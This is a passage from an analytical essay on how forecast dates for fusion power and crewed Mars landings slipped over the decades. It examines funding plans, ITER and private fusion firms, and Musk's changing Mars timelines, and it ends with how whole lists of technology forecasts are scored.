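These dates moved unevenly. Between 1974 and 1976 the target slipped by about ten years, when the fusion programme moved to a new agency that planned on a smaller budget. A congressional committee called the slippage "unacceptable" and added money. The target was later brought forward to 2000 because Congress wanted an earlier date. The Department of Energy kept the 2025 target only until 1995, and by 2000 it had no target date for commercial fusion.

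### What the 1976 plan promised

The new agency was the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) is the best evidence for the view that money was the problem, because the planners gave Congress several paths, called "Logics", each with a funding level and a date. The dates below are for a demonstration reactor, after which industry would still have had to develop commercial plants. The costs are in 1978 dollars and run from 1978 until the reactor starts.

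| Path | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic I | An arbitrary level, to develop basic understanding | "Might never be built" | Not given | Not given |
| Logic II | Grows moderately; new projects wait for money | About 2005 | $16.2 billion | $0.58 billion |
| Logic III | Ample but "reasonably limited" | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $0.74 billion |
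| Logic IV | Many problems tackled at once | About 1993 | $14.8 billion | $0.92 billion |
| Logic V | All reasonable requests met immediately | About 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.55 billion |

The slower Logic II would have cost more in total than Logic IV, because the laboratories would have had to keep running for another twelve years. Logic V would have been the most expensive because it included many more machines to test rival designs in parallel.

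People often quote a harsher version of the plan. In all-geo's *How to spend a lot of money on a problem*, for example, $9 billion a year leads to practical fusion by 1990 and $1 billion a year leads to "Fusion Never". ERDA's planners said only that a practical system *might* never be built at Logic I's pace, and they warned that the date would depend on more than money. Even with Logic III's funding, they thought a tokamak plant could start as early as 1995 or as late as 2005, depending on the results of physics and engineering tests.

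Congress adopted a version of the plan in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed in October 1980. The act set 1990 as the target for an engineering test device and 2000 for a demonstration reactor, but Congress never appropriated the money it authorised. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* recounts that the energy crisis was ending just as Carter signed the act.

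Adjusted for inflation, American spending on magnetic fusion peaked in 1977, a year after the plan came out. In 1978 Congress provided $325 million, slightly more than Logic II required and less than the $410 million for Logic III. Both paths needed much larger budgets after that, but spending held roughly level until 1984 and then fell. By 1998 it was about $99 million in 1978 dollars, compared with the $683 million required for Logic II and the $654 million for Logic III. Rowberg's figures for 1978 to 1998 add up to about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, which is 29% of the cost of Logic III and 41% of what the slower Logic II required over those years.

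ERDA's planners said they could aim for a reactor in 1998 if Congress paid for the Logic III plan, but Congress didn't. The lack of a reactor is therefore weak evidence of how well they forecast, and nobody can say whether the plan would have worked.

### Would more money have been enough?

Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that the field stagnated for twenty years after budgets collapsed in the late 1980s because nobody was investing enough to solve all the necessary problems, not because the physics was impossible. A fusion researcher has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the budget figures and the timing of the cuts support it. Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion's History*, found that every major rise or fall in support for fusion followed some outside event, and that scientific achievements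 alone had never produced a large, lasting increase. If that's right, Congress did not cut fusion funding mainly because the experiments were failing.

The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton is evidence that a lack of money does not fully explain the delay. It was the one large machine in the 1976 plan that the United States built, and Congress expected it to give the first major demonstration of scientific breakeven. It started about a year and a half later than planned and ran until 1997 without reaching breakeven. More money might have paid for a bigger successor, but this forecast failed even though Congress had paid for the machine.

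The planners had been extrapolating far beyond existing results. In 1976, according to ERDA, tokamaks heated their electrons to between a tenth and a fifth of the temperature that a reactor needs. Experimenters heated plasma with beams of about 0.3 megawatts, and a reactor might need around 100. Theory also predicted that heat would start to escape differently at temperatures just above those already reached. Atoms knocked off the wall could also cool the plasma or make it shrink and become unstable. Researchers could only find out how bad these losses were by building larger and hotter machines, each of which took years.

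The second piece of evidence is foreign spending. *Data for Figures*, from the congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), converts each country's fusion budget into the number of person-years it would buy at local industrial wages. Between 1980 and 1986, the American figure fell from about 23,200 to 17,300, while Western Europe's rose from 21,400 to 29,000. The total for the United States, Europe and Japan rose from about 64,000 in 1980 to 77,000 in 1982, then fell to about 65,000 by 1986. The 1986 budget in ERDA's Logic III plan converts to roughly 63,000, so the three programmes together spent about as much that year as ERDA had wanted the United States to spend alone.

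This comparison is rough, and it overstates the combined effort because Europe, Japan and the United States each built a large tokamak, so much of their work overlapped. Still, it suggests that a shortage of money better explains why America missed its date than why there is no fusion plant anywhere.

According to Rowberg, the fusion power that tokamaks produced rose by a factor of nearly one trillion over the thirty years to 2000. A forecaster could see this progress and still badly misjudge how much more was needed. Once a plasma gives off enough energy, engineers have to turn that energy into electricity, remove the waste from the plasma and keep the plant supplied with fuel. Rowberg expected this to be about as difficult as the underlying science.

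Tritium is the clearest example. It decays with a half-life of about 12 years, so there is almost none in nature. Rafelski and Steinmetz calculate that a plant supplying one gigawatt of electricity would consume about 160 kilograms of it a year, whereas the JET experiment was licensed to store 90 grams. The plant would have to breed its own supply by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when a neutron hits it. Each fusion reaction consumes one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. Some neutrons escape or hit something else, and some tritium decays or gets lost, so the plant would also need materials that multiply neutrons. This works in calculations, but no one has run the full cycle in a power plant.

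The same neutrons carry about 80% of the reaction's energy, which the lithium layer also has to capture. They damage the reactor's structure and make parts of it radioactive. Rafelski and Steinmetz conclude that large magnetic reactors have no future in civilian power. That goes well beyond their evidence, which shows that the breeding and shielding are difficult and expensive, but not that they can't be done. The two physicists also favour rival methods, including laser-driven reactions that release few or no neutrons.

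Underfunding is one reason fusion still has unsolved engineering problems. The 1976 planners budgeted $500 million for a reactor to test components and materials under heavy neutron bombardment, along with smaller facilities for tritium and neutron damage, but the United States never built the test reactor. Full funding would probably have brought a demonstration reactor much closer, but tests might have revealed further problems, so it might not have arrived by 1998.

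### ITER and the private companies

Most of the world's public effort since the 1980s has gone into one machine, the international tokamak ITER in southern France. Its designers want a Q of 10, meaning ten times as much fusion power as the heating power put into the plasma, but it will not generate electricity. The partners were supposed to decide on construction in 1998 but postponed the decision. Congress ended American participation that year, though the United States later rejoined, and the partners did not sign the construction agreement until 2006.

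They then expected a first plasma in 2016. That date moved to 2019 and then to 2025, and under ITER's 2024 schedule, research will begin in 2034 with a more complete machine. The start of full operation with deuterium and tritium is easier to compare across schedules. In 2010, managers expected it in 2027. They moved the date to 2035 in 2016, and to 2039 in 2024. It therefore slipped 12 years over a 14-year period, a slippage rate of 0.86. Almost all of ITER's delay came after governments had committed the money, in a project whose partners each build different parts of the machine.

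Private companies have promised to go faster. Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, said in 2014 that it could have a prototype of a truck-sized reactor within five years. It never demonstrated one and has dropped the project. TAE Technologies, in California, said in 2019 that it would bring fusion to market in about five years, but by 2025 it was aiming for the early 2030s. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT, has had shorter delays. In 2018 it planned to run its test tokamak, SPARC, by 2025, and at the start of 2026 it was aiming for 2027. Its target for a power plant has stayed in the early 2030s.

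Helion Energy, in Washington state, made the boldest promise still outstanding when it agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity by 2028. In *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, Neuhauser (2026) found that the company had removed from its website a prediction that its Orion plant would begin producing electricity by that year. Helion now says on the site that Orion will begin "initial operations" in 2028, but doesn't define the term. A Helion director told a conference that the plant would not reach its full 50 megawatts before 2029 or 2030. This is a smaller retreat than it sounds, since Helion had always allowed time to build up to full power. But it's no longer clear that the company expects to deliver any electricity in 2028.

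Helion has retreated further from its original goal for Polaris, the prototype that comes before Orion. The company first said that Polaris could demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as early as 2024. It now aims only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which means converting some of the fusion energy into electricity, even if the machine consumes more than it produces. Helion explained the change by saying that the industry had never defined net electricity well. The original goal has no slippage rate because the company replaced it with an easier one.

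Two plasma physicists questioned Helion's design in papers published in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Karl Lackner found that the fuel's nuclei probably won't stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion's approach requires. Helion replies that it can recover electricity far more efficiently than past machines did, and can finish each pulse before the nuclei cool. It has published less of its research than its competitors have, so outsiders can't easily check these claims.

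Fusion companies continue to attract investment and win regulatory approval. In June 2026 Helion received two state licences for Orion. Helion says this made it the first company with the approvals needed to build and operate a fusion power plant (World Nuclear News, *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone*, 2026). The licences concern radiation safety and don't show that the machine will work. By September, Helion's latest funding round had grown to $500 million (Stiffler, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*, 2026).

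### How fast has the date moved?

Fusion is the standard example of a technology whose expected arrival moves back a year for every year that passes. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) even describes the promised wait as growing to match the age of the research programme. Rose's forecast nearly fits the year-for-year pattern. The early end of his range was 1993, then 25 years away. Fifty years after his forecast, in 2018, Temming reported that optimistic estimates put the first plants on the grid no sooner than 2040, 22 years away. The earliest date had moved 47 years in 50, a slippage rate of 0.94.

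*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) uses a larger collection of 45 statements about fusion's arrival, published between 1986 and 2022. It fits one straight line to the forecasts for demonstration plants and another to those for commercial plants. The expected wait fell by about 0.25 years per year for a demonstration plant and about 0.43 for a commercial one. If the wait shrinks by 0.25 years each year, the expected date moves 0.75 years later, so the slippage rates are about 0.75 and 0.57.

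Neither trend is statistically significant. If there were no real trend, chance alone would produce one at least this strong about 21% of the time for demonstration plants and 17% for commercial ones. Extending the trend lines until the wait reaches zero also gives an absurd result, because the first commercial plant would arrive in about 2100, five years before the first demonstration plant.

Curved lines fit the data better. From the curve for demonstration plants, Takeda and colleagues read off how far away fusion seemed at different times, and concluded that progress was accelerating. Their figures give very different slippage rates depending on the starting point:

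| Starting point | Expected wait then | Expected wait in the 2023 review | Slippage rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 years earlier | 19.3 years | 17.8 years | 0.95 |
| 20 years earlier | 28.3 years | 17.8 years | 0.48 |
| 10 years earlier | 27.8 years | 17.8 years | 0 |

Forecasts over the last thirty years almost exactly fit the joke that fusion never gets any closer, although over the last ten years fusion looks exactly on schedule. The recent improvement may reflect real advances, such as stronger magnets, or a change in who makes the forecasts, since several of the latest entries report private companies' plans. Takeda, who is chief strategist of a Japanese fusion start-up according to Gizmodo, also has a stake in the industry.

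A worse problem with the data is that about a dozen of the 45 entries are versions of the joke itself. One author wrote that fusion had been 50 years away "since I was a boy", and Takeda and colleagues count this as a forecast of 50 years. They do the same with a book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. They defend this by arguing that people who repeat the joke probably share its sentiment. But data that include the joke can't be used as an independent test of whether it is true.

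This review is one of three compilations behind a plot that Rafelski and Steinmetz published in September 2026. The horizontal axis shows the year of each forecast, from 1986 to 2025, and the vertical axis shows the predicted year of success. Black points are forecasts for demonstration or pilot plants and red points are forecasts for commercial power, with a dashed line fitted to each set. A shaded area at the bottom marks dates that had already passed when the forecast was made. Another at the top marks forecasts more than 60 years ahead, which Rafelski and Steinmetz regard as wild guesses.

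The slope of a fitted line on this plot is the slippage rate. A line with a slope below 1 eventually meets the edge of the lower shaded area, where the wait reaches zero. Rafelski and Steinmetz conclude from the plot that a conventional magnetic reactor won't be available in the foreseeable future, whereas Takeda and colleagues took some of the same forecasts as a sign of accelerating progress. The points can't settle the disagreement because they show what people expected, not how much work remains. Rafelski and Steinmetz also say they would be surprised if no reactor unrelated to ITER were running before 2039.

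## What became of the dates set for landing people on Mars?

By December 2026 nobody had flown to Mars. NASA and several American presidents have proposed dates since 1969, and each plan lost its funding or was put behind other projects, mainly because of the cost. Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002, has named dates since 2009. Those that have come due passed without SpaceX landing even an uncrewed craft there. Mars planners knew from the start that physics allowed the trip, whereas fusion researchers had to find out whether a plasma could release enough energy to be useful. The missed Mars dates therefore reflect money, priorities and engineering more than undiscovered science.

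### Government plans

Wernher von Braun, the German engineer who later led the development of America's Moon rocket, worked out the first detailed plan for landing people on Mars. In *The Mars Project* (1953), ferry rockets make 950 flights to assemble and fuel ten ships in Earth orbit, which then carry 70 people to Mars. He wanted to show that ordinary chemical fuels would be enough. In *Collier's* magazine in 1954, he wrote that people would certainly go to Mars but would not be ready for a century or more. His landing craft were gliders, but in 1965 the Mariner 4 probe found that the Martian air is far too thin to hold them up.

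In August 1969, two weeks after the first Moon landing, von Braun presented a plan to the Space Task Group, a committee President Nixon had asked to plan NASA's future. He said that twelve people in two nuclear-powered ships could leave in November 1981 and reach Mars in August 1982. His date had moved about 70 years closer in 15 years, a slippage rate of nearly −5. It was still wrong, so a forecast date can move rapidly closer even when the event is not near.

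The committee's report that September gave Nixon a choice of budgets, with the first expedition in 1983, in 1986 or at no fixed date. Either dated option would have required roughly doubling NASA's budget. Nixon was already cutting it, and polls showed that most Americans opposed paying for a flight to Mars. In 1972 he approved only the space shuttle, and a year later the government cancelled the nuclear engine that the Mars ships needed. As with the 1976 fusion plan, the government never provided the money that the dates depended on.

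The first President Bush tried again on July 20, 1989, the twentieth anniversary of the Moon landing. He proposed a space station, a permanent return to the Moon and then a flight to Mars. In May 1990 he set a deadline of 2019. NASA's planners had put the cost at about $500 billion over two to three decades. Congress refused to pay for more than small studies, and President Clinton dropped the goal in 1996. In 2019, no astronaut had gone beyond low Earth orbit since 1972.

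The next three presidents kept changing the destination. President George W. Bush chose the Moon first, with Mars at some later time. In 2010 President Obama cancelled that Moon programme and said that astronauts could orbit Mars by the mid-2030s, with a landing to follow. President Trump sent NASA back to the Moon in 2017. NASA then estimated 2034 for its own crewed Mars mission, according to *Elon Musk Postpones Mars Plans in Favor of Building “Moon City”* (Schneid, 2026).

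Congress asked for an independent assessment of whether NASA could send a crew to orbit Mars in 2033. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre that advises the White House, reported in 2019 that even with an unlimited budget NASA could not develop and test the equipment in time. The institute thought 2037 was the earliest date that avoided large risks, and it estimated the cost at about $120 billion. A landing would need more equipment and more money.

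Trump mentioned Mars again in his second inaugural address, in January 2025, but a White House order that December set a Moon landing by 2028 as the main goal. The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* points out that the order mentioned Mars only in passing. NASA's current head, Jared Isaacman, thinks that investing in nuclear power and propulsion may be the way to put four astronauts on Mars in the next 10 to 15 years with the fewest miracles. He has announced an uncrewed nuclear-electric rocket, *SR-1 Freedom*, due to leave for Mars in late 2028 with three miniature helicopters. In *Trying to understand Freedom*, the writer Maciej Cegłowski (2026) doubts that NASA has the money for the rocket.

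In 1969 a senior NASA engineer thought a landing was 13 years away, and in 2026 the head of NASA talks of 10 to 15 years. The expected date has slipped by 54 to 59 years in 57 years, a slippage rate close to one year per year. Both men made their dates depend on spending that nobody had approved, and NASA did not work steadily towards Mars in between. The rate mostly reflects how often governments restarted their planning from scratch.

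### Cheaper private proposals

The engineer Robert Zubrin thought NASA's $500 billion plan was expensive because it tried to do everything at once. In 1990 he and David Baker, a colleague at the aerospace company Martin Marietta, proposed Mars Direct. An uncrewed return vehicle would go first and make its own fuel from hydrogen brought from Earth and carbon dioxide in the Martian air. Four astronauts would follow about two years later, once they knew a fuelled ship was waiting for them. This avoids carrying the return fuel from Earth, and Zubrin thought it would cut the cost to $20–30 billion and allow a landing within about ten years. NASA borrowed the idea for later studies, but no government paid for the mission, so the estimate remains untested.

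Mars One, a Dutch company, had much less basis for its dates. In 2012 it said it would land four settlers in 2023 on a one-way trip, which it hoped to fund partly through a television show. By the end of 2016 it had delayed the landing by nine years, to 2032. It went bankrupt in January 2019 without having built a spacecraft. Giving its forecasts the same weight as those of NASA or SpaceX would make the field look worse than its serious participants were.

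### What Musk said, and when

Musk's statements are the best record of how one person's dates for Mars have changed. Cegłowski has collected them in a chronology, *Musk on Mars*, which he began in 2021 while arguing with SpaceX enthusiasts. Cegłowski is plainly a critic, but Schneid gives matching dates for 2016, 2017, 2020, 2021 and 2025, partly from *Time* magazine's own interview with Musk.

Flights to Mars are practical only during launch windows, which open about every 26 months, when Earth and Mars are suitably placed. Most of Musk's dates since 2016 refer to particular windows. He usually expected an uncrewed test first, with people to follow one or two windows later.

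| Statement | Uncrewed mission | Date named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | An automated ship, to test the trip there and back | By 2020 |
| April 2016 | Red Dragon, a modified version of SpaceX's existing capsule | 2018 |
| February 2017 | Red Dragon | 2020 |
| September 2017 | Cargo ships of the much larger design that became Starship | 2022 |
| December 2020 | A first uncrewed ship | 2022 |
| October 2023 | A test landing | By 2027 |
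| September 2024 | The first Starships | 2026 |
| May 2025 | Five Starships | 2026 |
| December 2026 | A first Starship landing | 2031 or 2032 |

SpaceX abandoned Red Dragon in July 2017 in favour of the larger rocket. Two months later, Musk told a conference that the 2022 date was "not a typo, although it is aspirational". Around the same time, he said he was "fairly confident" that the ship would be ready to launch in about five years, as Kelvey reports in *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan*. Because Musk expressed different degrees of confidence, critics and admirers can each quote a remark that supports their view.

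In August 2025 SpaceX was still aiming for the 2026 launch window for Mars, according to Space.com's *What's next for SpaceX's Starship Mars rocket after Flight 10 success?* Musk planned to send 5 landers in that window, 20 in the next, 100 in 2031 and 500 in 2033, but none had left by early December 2026.

The dates for landing people started earlier and varied more:

| Statement | Crewed mission | Date named |
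| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | An astronaut on Mars | 2020 or 2025 |
| 2011 | A person on Mars | 2021 at best, 2026 to 2031 at worst |
| 2012 | The first people on Mars | 2024 to 2027 |
| 2013 | A round trip | 2025 |
| June 2016 | People launch in 2024 | Arrival in 2025 |
| September 2017 | The first crew departs | 2024 |
| December 2020 | A landing | 2026, or 2024 with luck |
| December 2021 | A landing | 2026 at best, 2031 at worst |
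| September 2024 | The first crewed flights | 2028 |
| March 2025 | A landing | 2029 possible, 2031 "more likely" |
| July 2026 | People on Mars | 2031 to 2033 |

In July 2026, Musk said that people would reach Mars in about five to seven years and that the first ship would land a few years before them, according to *马斯克再次更新人类登陆火星时间表，称“大约5至7年后”能实现* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Musk's dates for a city concern a much later and vaguer event:

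| Statement | City | Date named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2016 | One million people | 20 to 50 launch windows after the first landing |
| April 2024 | An independent colony | Within two decades, so by about 2044 |
| September 2024 | A self-sustaining city | In about 20 years, so about 2044 |
| September 2025 | A self-sustaining colony | Within 30 years, so by 2055 |
| February 2026 | A "self-growing" city | In 20 to 30 years, so 2046 to 2056 |

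The April 2024 plan comes from an account by the Davidson Institute, an Israeli science education centre, of a talk to SpaceX employees. For the last entry, Cegłowski's chronology gives 2056 to 2066 in brackets, which is ten years too late for a statement made in 2026.

Twenty launch windows last about 43 years and fifty last about 108. If the first people had arrived in 2025, as Musk then expected, the 2016 forecast implied a city in 2068 at the earliest. In 2024 he expected a self-sustaining city in about 2044. He may have had a smaller city in mind, since the 2024 statement gave no population. If he meant one of the same size, he had moved his hardest and most distant goal decades closer while missing the dates for easier steps that had to come first, including the first landing.

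### How fast did the dates move?

Anyone who wants a single slippage rate for Musk's crewed landings has to choose two statements to compare. These pairs use whole calendar years:

| First statement | Second statement | Movement | Slippage rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011: 2021 at best | December 2021: 2026 at best | 5 years in 10 | 0.5 |
| 2011: 2031 at worst | December 2021: 2031 at worst | 0 years in 10 | 0 |
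| 2016: launch in 2024 | 2025: landing "more likely" in 2031 | 7 years in 9 | 0.8 |
| 2016: landing in 2025 | 2025: landing "more likely" in 2031 | 6 years in 9 | 0.7 |
| December 2021: 2026 at best | July 2026: 2031 at the earliest | 5 years in 5 | 1 |

On the first pair, Musk was late but making progress, because the best-case wait fell from ten years to five. If the date had kept slipping by half a year every year, the landing would have come in 2031, twenty years after the 2011 statement. On the second pair, which comes from the same two interviews, he was exactly on schedule. The last pair suggests that he has made no progress since 2021.

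Some of these differences come from comparing unlike things. The figure of 0.8 compares a launch with a landing, and correcting for this lowers it to 0.7. It also compares a firm plan with a date that Musk described only as more likely than another. Even an honest best-case date should usually prove too early, because it assumes that nothing will go wrong. The 2011 forecast ran to 2031, so it hasn't failed yet.

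Musk's statement of December 2020 is harder to defend. He said he was "highly confident" of landing people on Mars in 2026, and the only other date he gave was earlier. A year later he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that five years was the best case, but in *Time*'s Person of the Year interview for 2021 he said he would "be surprised" if SpaceX took longer than that. Someone scoring these forecasts would count the Fridman answer as a wide range that is still open and the *Time* answer as a near-certain forecast that has just failed. They can therefore change the result by choosing one interview over another from the same period.

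Launch windows can also turn a small technical delay into a large change in the date. If engineers finish a ship one month after a window closes, they have to wait roughly two more years. This matters most when the two statements are only a few years apart.

The dates for an uncrewed landing are easier to compare, because the ship has been Starship or its direct predecessor since 2017 and Musk has described much the same test each time. The first flight was planned for five years ahead in September 2017, and as of December 2026 the first landing is still planned for five or six years ahead. The date has therefore moved nine or ten years in nine years, a slippage rate of 1 or slightly more. That is worse than the 0.86 for full operation of the fusion machine ITER, though Musk's original date was much closer when he set it.

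### The turn to the Moon

In January 2025 Musk dismissed a suggestion that Mars ships might use propellant from the Moon. "No, we're going straight to Mars", he wrote, and called the Moon "a distraction". On February 8, 2026, he announced that SpaceX had "already shifted focus" to building a city on the Moon. He thought this might take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for Mars. He said SpaceX would still begin a city on Mars in about five to seven years, but the Moon had priority.

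Musk said he favored the Moon because engineers can test things and correct them far faster there than on Mars. A rocket can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days, while a trip to Mars takes six months and has to wait for a launch window. This is a good argument, but The Space Review notes that it has always been true, and SpaceX had previously accepted the slower pace. By 2026, however, the company's business and the government's priorities had changed.

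SpaceX had a contract worth nearly $3 billion to build the lander for NASA's return to the Moon, and NASA was under pressure to get there before China. Starship's repeated failures had helped delay that landing until 2028 at the earliest, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*. Sean Duffy, NASA's temporary head in 2025, had threatened to give the work to a competitor. SpaceX had also just bought Musk's AI company, xAI, and planned to put up to a million data-centre satellites into orbit. Musk wanted to build later satellites in factories on the Moon and launch them with an electromagnetic track.

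Zubrin called the change "a huge mistake" because the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city, and he doubted that data centres in space could compete with those on the ground. Cegłowski argues that Musk's original plan is now impossible because SpaceX has shareholders to satisfy and an AI business that will consume any amount of money. SpaceX's president had said in 2018 that the company couldn't sell shares to the public until it was flying regularly to Mars, since shareholders would never accept the expense, but it went public in June 2026.

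Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's prospectus offers Musk a billion extra shares if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and a million people live permanently on Mars. He still has a financial reason to go, though a distant one, so "impossible" is too strong. But Cegłowski is right that Mars missions now have to compete for money with projects that could pay off much sooner. On an August call with investors, Musk described lunar factories run by robots as the step before Mars (Gerut, *'Pure insanity'*, 2026).

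Musk's later statements in 2026 are hard to reconcile. In July he spoke of carrying thousands of people to the Moon and Mars within ten years, and perhaps tens of thousands to a lunar base. Folk (2026) reports in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* that he admitted the second figure was outrageous when only a dozen or so people had ever been there. In an interview with the podcaster Tim Pool, he said he hoped a Starship would land on Mars in five or six years. He said the first would carry no crew, for safety (Kommersant, *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет*, December 7, 2026).

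Since February, Musk has kept roughly the same timeline for Mars but expects to achieve less in it. In February he expected SpaceX to start a city there in five to seven years. By July he expected the first people to arrive in that same period, and by December he expected only an uncrewed test. In the December interview, he apparently gave no new date for a crewed landing. If people had to wait for the first launch window after a successful test in 2031 or 2032, they couldn't leave before 2033.

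Musk's dates for the Moon are closer. He expects uncrewed lunar landings in 2028 and sees a good chance of a crewed one by the end of that year (RT en Español, *Musk pone fecha al aterrizaje de su gigantesca nave espacial en Marte*, 2026). These dates will be easier to check, and he could not attribute a delay to the position of the planets.

### How close is Starship to being able to go?

In 2019 Musk said that Starship could be carrying people to orbit within a year. Its first test flight came in April 2023, and the first 13 flights were deliberately suborbital. The fourteenth, on September 28, 2026, was the first to reach orbit, and it carried no people. One of the upper stage's six engines shut down early, and controllers announced that they would not continue to orbit. About ten minutes later they decided that the remaining engines were good enough. The ship released 26 Starlink internet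 satellites and came down after less than two orbits instead of the planned six (Foust 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*).

SpaceX reached orbit again on November 13. It had hoped to catch the returning booster with the launch tower's mechanical arms, but called off the catch and brought the booster down in the Gulf of Mexico (Dinner, *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*, 2026). The next day the tower caught the upper stage for the first time (Barker and Rains, *SpaceX completes historic 'catch' at Texas base after Starship returns to Earth*, 2026). In September, Musk had given the upper-stage catch a 50 to 60% chance. SpaceX still has to refly a recovered upper stage, which Musk hopes to do by early 2027. He hopes to achieve rapid reuse of the whole rocket later that year.

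A Starship that has reached Earth orbit doesn't have enough propellant left to go to Mars, so tanker versions would have to refill it there. Scientific American's opinion piece *We’re Not Going to Mars Anytime Soon* (March 2025) estimates that one ship might need 10 to 20 tankers. Each tanker would have to dock with another huge spacecraft and transfer methane and oxygen, which are so cold that they readily boil away. SpaceX has moved several tonnes of oxygen between tanks inside one Starship, but by August 2026 it had not tried a transfer between two ships (Space Daily, *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars*, 2026). The two flights since then carried satellites and tested recovery. The lack of refilling in orbit was enough on its own to prevent Starship from making the 2026 window.

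The ship would then have to slow down in Mars's thin air and land on its engines. NASA's heaviest Mars rovers weigh about a tonne, while Musk wants each Starship to carry up to 300 tonnes of cargo. An uncrewed test would be complete once the ship landed safely, but a crew would also need radiation protection and life support for a round trip of about two years without resupply from Earth. The longest single stay on the International Space Station, which gets regular deliveries, is 374 days. To come home, the crew would need either fuel sent ahead or a factory, which nobody has built, to make methane from Martian ice and carbon dioxide.

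The opinion piece correctly predicted that none of this would be ready for 2026. Its author also expected Starship to reach orbit and land safely "in short order", but that took another year and a half. Cegłowski has argued elsewhere that a crewed mission would cost about half a trillion dollars and could not happen before 2050. That forecast is as untested as Musk's and could also be wrong.

### What SpaceX did achieve

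While Musk was missing his Mars dates, SpaceX became the world's largest launch company. In 2008, after three failures that nearly ended the company, its Falcon 1 became the first privately developed liquid-fuelled rocket to reach orbit. The larger Falcon 9 followed in 2010. In December 2015 SpaceX landed a Falcon 9 booster after an orbital launch, and it later made reusing boosters routine. In May 2020 it carried two NASA astronauts to the International Space Station, the first time a private company had put people into orbit.

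Falcon 9 flew twice in 2010, seven times in 2015 and about 25 times in 2020. In 2025 it flew 165 times, more than three launches a week. Musk told investors in August 2026 that SpaceX's Falcon rockets put about 2,500 tons a year into orbit, which he claimed was 80 to 90% of the world total. Much of that cargo is SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, so the figure overstates demand from other customers but not the rockets' capability.

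Several of these achievements were late as well. In 2011 Musk announced that the Falcon Heavy, a rocket made from three Falcon 9 boosters, would first launch in 2013, but it first flew in 2018. NASA had hoped that SpaceX would be carrying its astronauts by 2017, but this didn't happen until 2020. Ryan Westerdahl, a former SpaceX engineer whom Gerut interviewed, says Musk is "usually off by a few years". According to Westerdahl, Musk sets dates that he thinks the company can meet and that his engineers haven't yet persuaded him are impossible.

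Westerdahl's rule fits the rockets better than it fits Mars. Falcon Heavy and the astronaut flights had customers waiting and a fairly fixed design, and both arrived three to five years late. The first uncrewed Starship landing on Mars is at least nine years behind the 2017 plan. No customer is paying for it, and SpaceX has redesigned the ship several times and put other work first. Someone who judged Musk only by his record on Mars would have expected Falcon 9 to fail. Falcon 9's success was also a poor guide to when SpaceX would reach Mars, because most of what a Mars flight needs beyond cheap launches had not been built.

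## How often do long-range technology forecasts come true?

Fewer than half of long-range technology forecasts come true when judged against their predicted dates. Under looser criteria, the share has reached about three-quarters. Forecasts about computing and information have been clearly more accurate than the rest. These figures come from whole lists of forecasts, whereas critics chose AI, fusion and Mars because forecasts about them had already missed their dates.

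### What a list of failures leaves out

A list of overpromised technologies excludes any that arrived on schedule, so its success rate is zero no matter how good forecasters are in general. This is an example of selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases by how they turned out.

Imagine that a magazine printed 40 dated forecasts in 1970: 10 about computing, 10 about energy and spaceflight, and 20 about other things. By now, 16 of the technologies have arrived on time, 14 have arrived late and 10 haven't arrived. A writer could get very different success rates from the same magazine:

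| Forecasts the writer chooses | Number | Arrived on time | Arrived by now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 40 | 16 (40%) | 30 (75%) |
| Famous overpromises | 24 | 0 (0%) | 14 (58%) |
| Technologies in use today | 30 | 16 (53%) | 30 (100%) |
| Computing | 10 | 8 (80%) | 10 (100%) |
| Energy and spaceflight | 10 | 1 (10%) | 5 (50%) |

Every row is accurate, but only the top one shows how often the magazine was right. Someone judging a new computing forecast might still prefer the computing row, although it covers only ten cases. The famous overpromises look better in the last column, because more than half of them did arrive.

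To fill in the top row for real forecasts, researchers need a list written in advance and must score every entry.

### Scoring whole lists

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate the list. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) gives the scale as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. Satellite broadcasts direct to homes and the widespread use of computers in business received the best ratings, while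 human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining received the worst.

That pass mark is stricter than it looks. If seven judges rated a forecast "Okay" and the eighth chose "Not Yet", the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail, though a "Bingo" from one of the seven would have saved it. The judges also disagreed widely about how many of the innovations had happened, partly because some entries, such as new techniques for keeping fit, were vague. The test was easier on timing, since an innovation could arrive at any point in 33 years.

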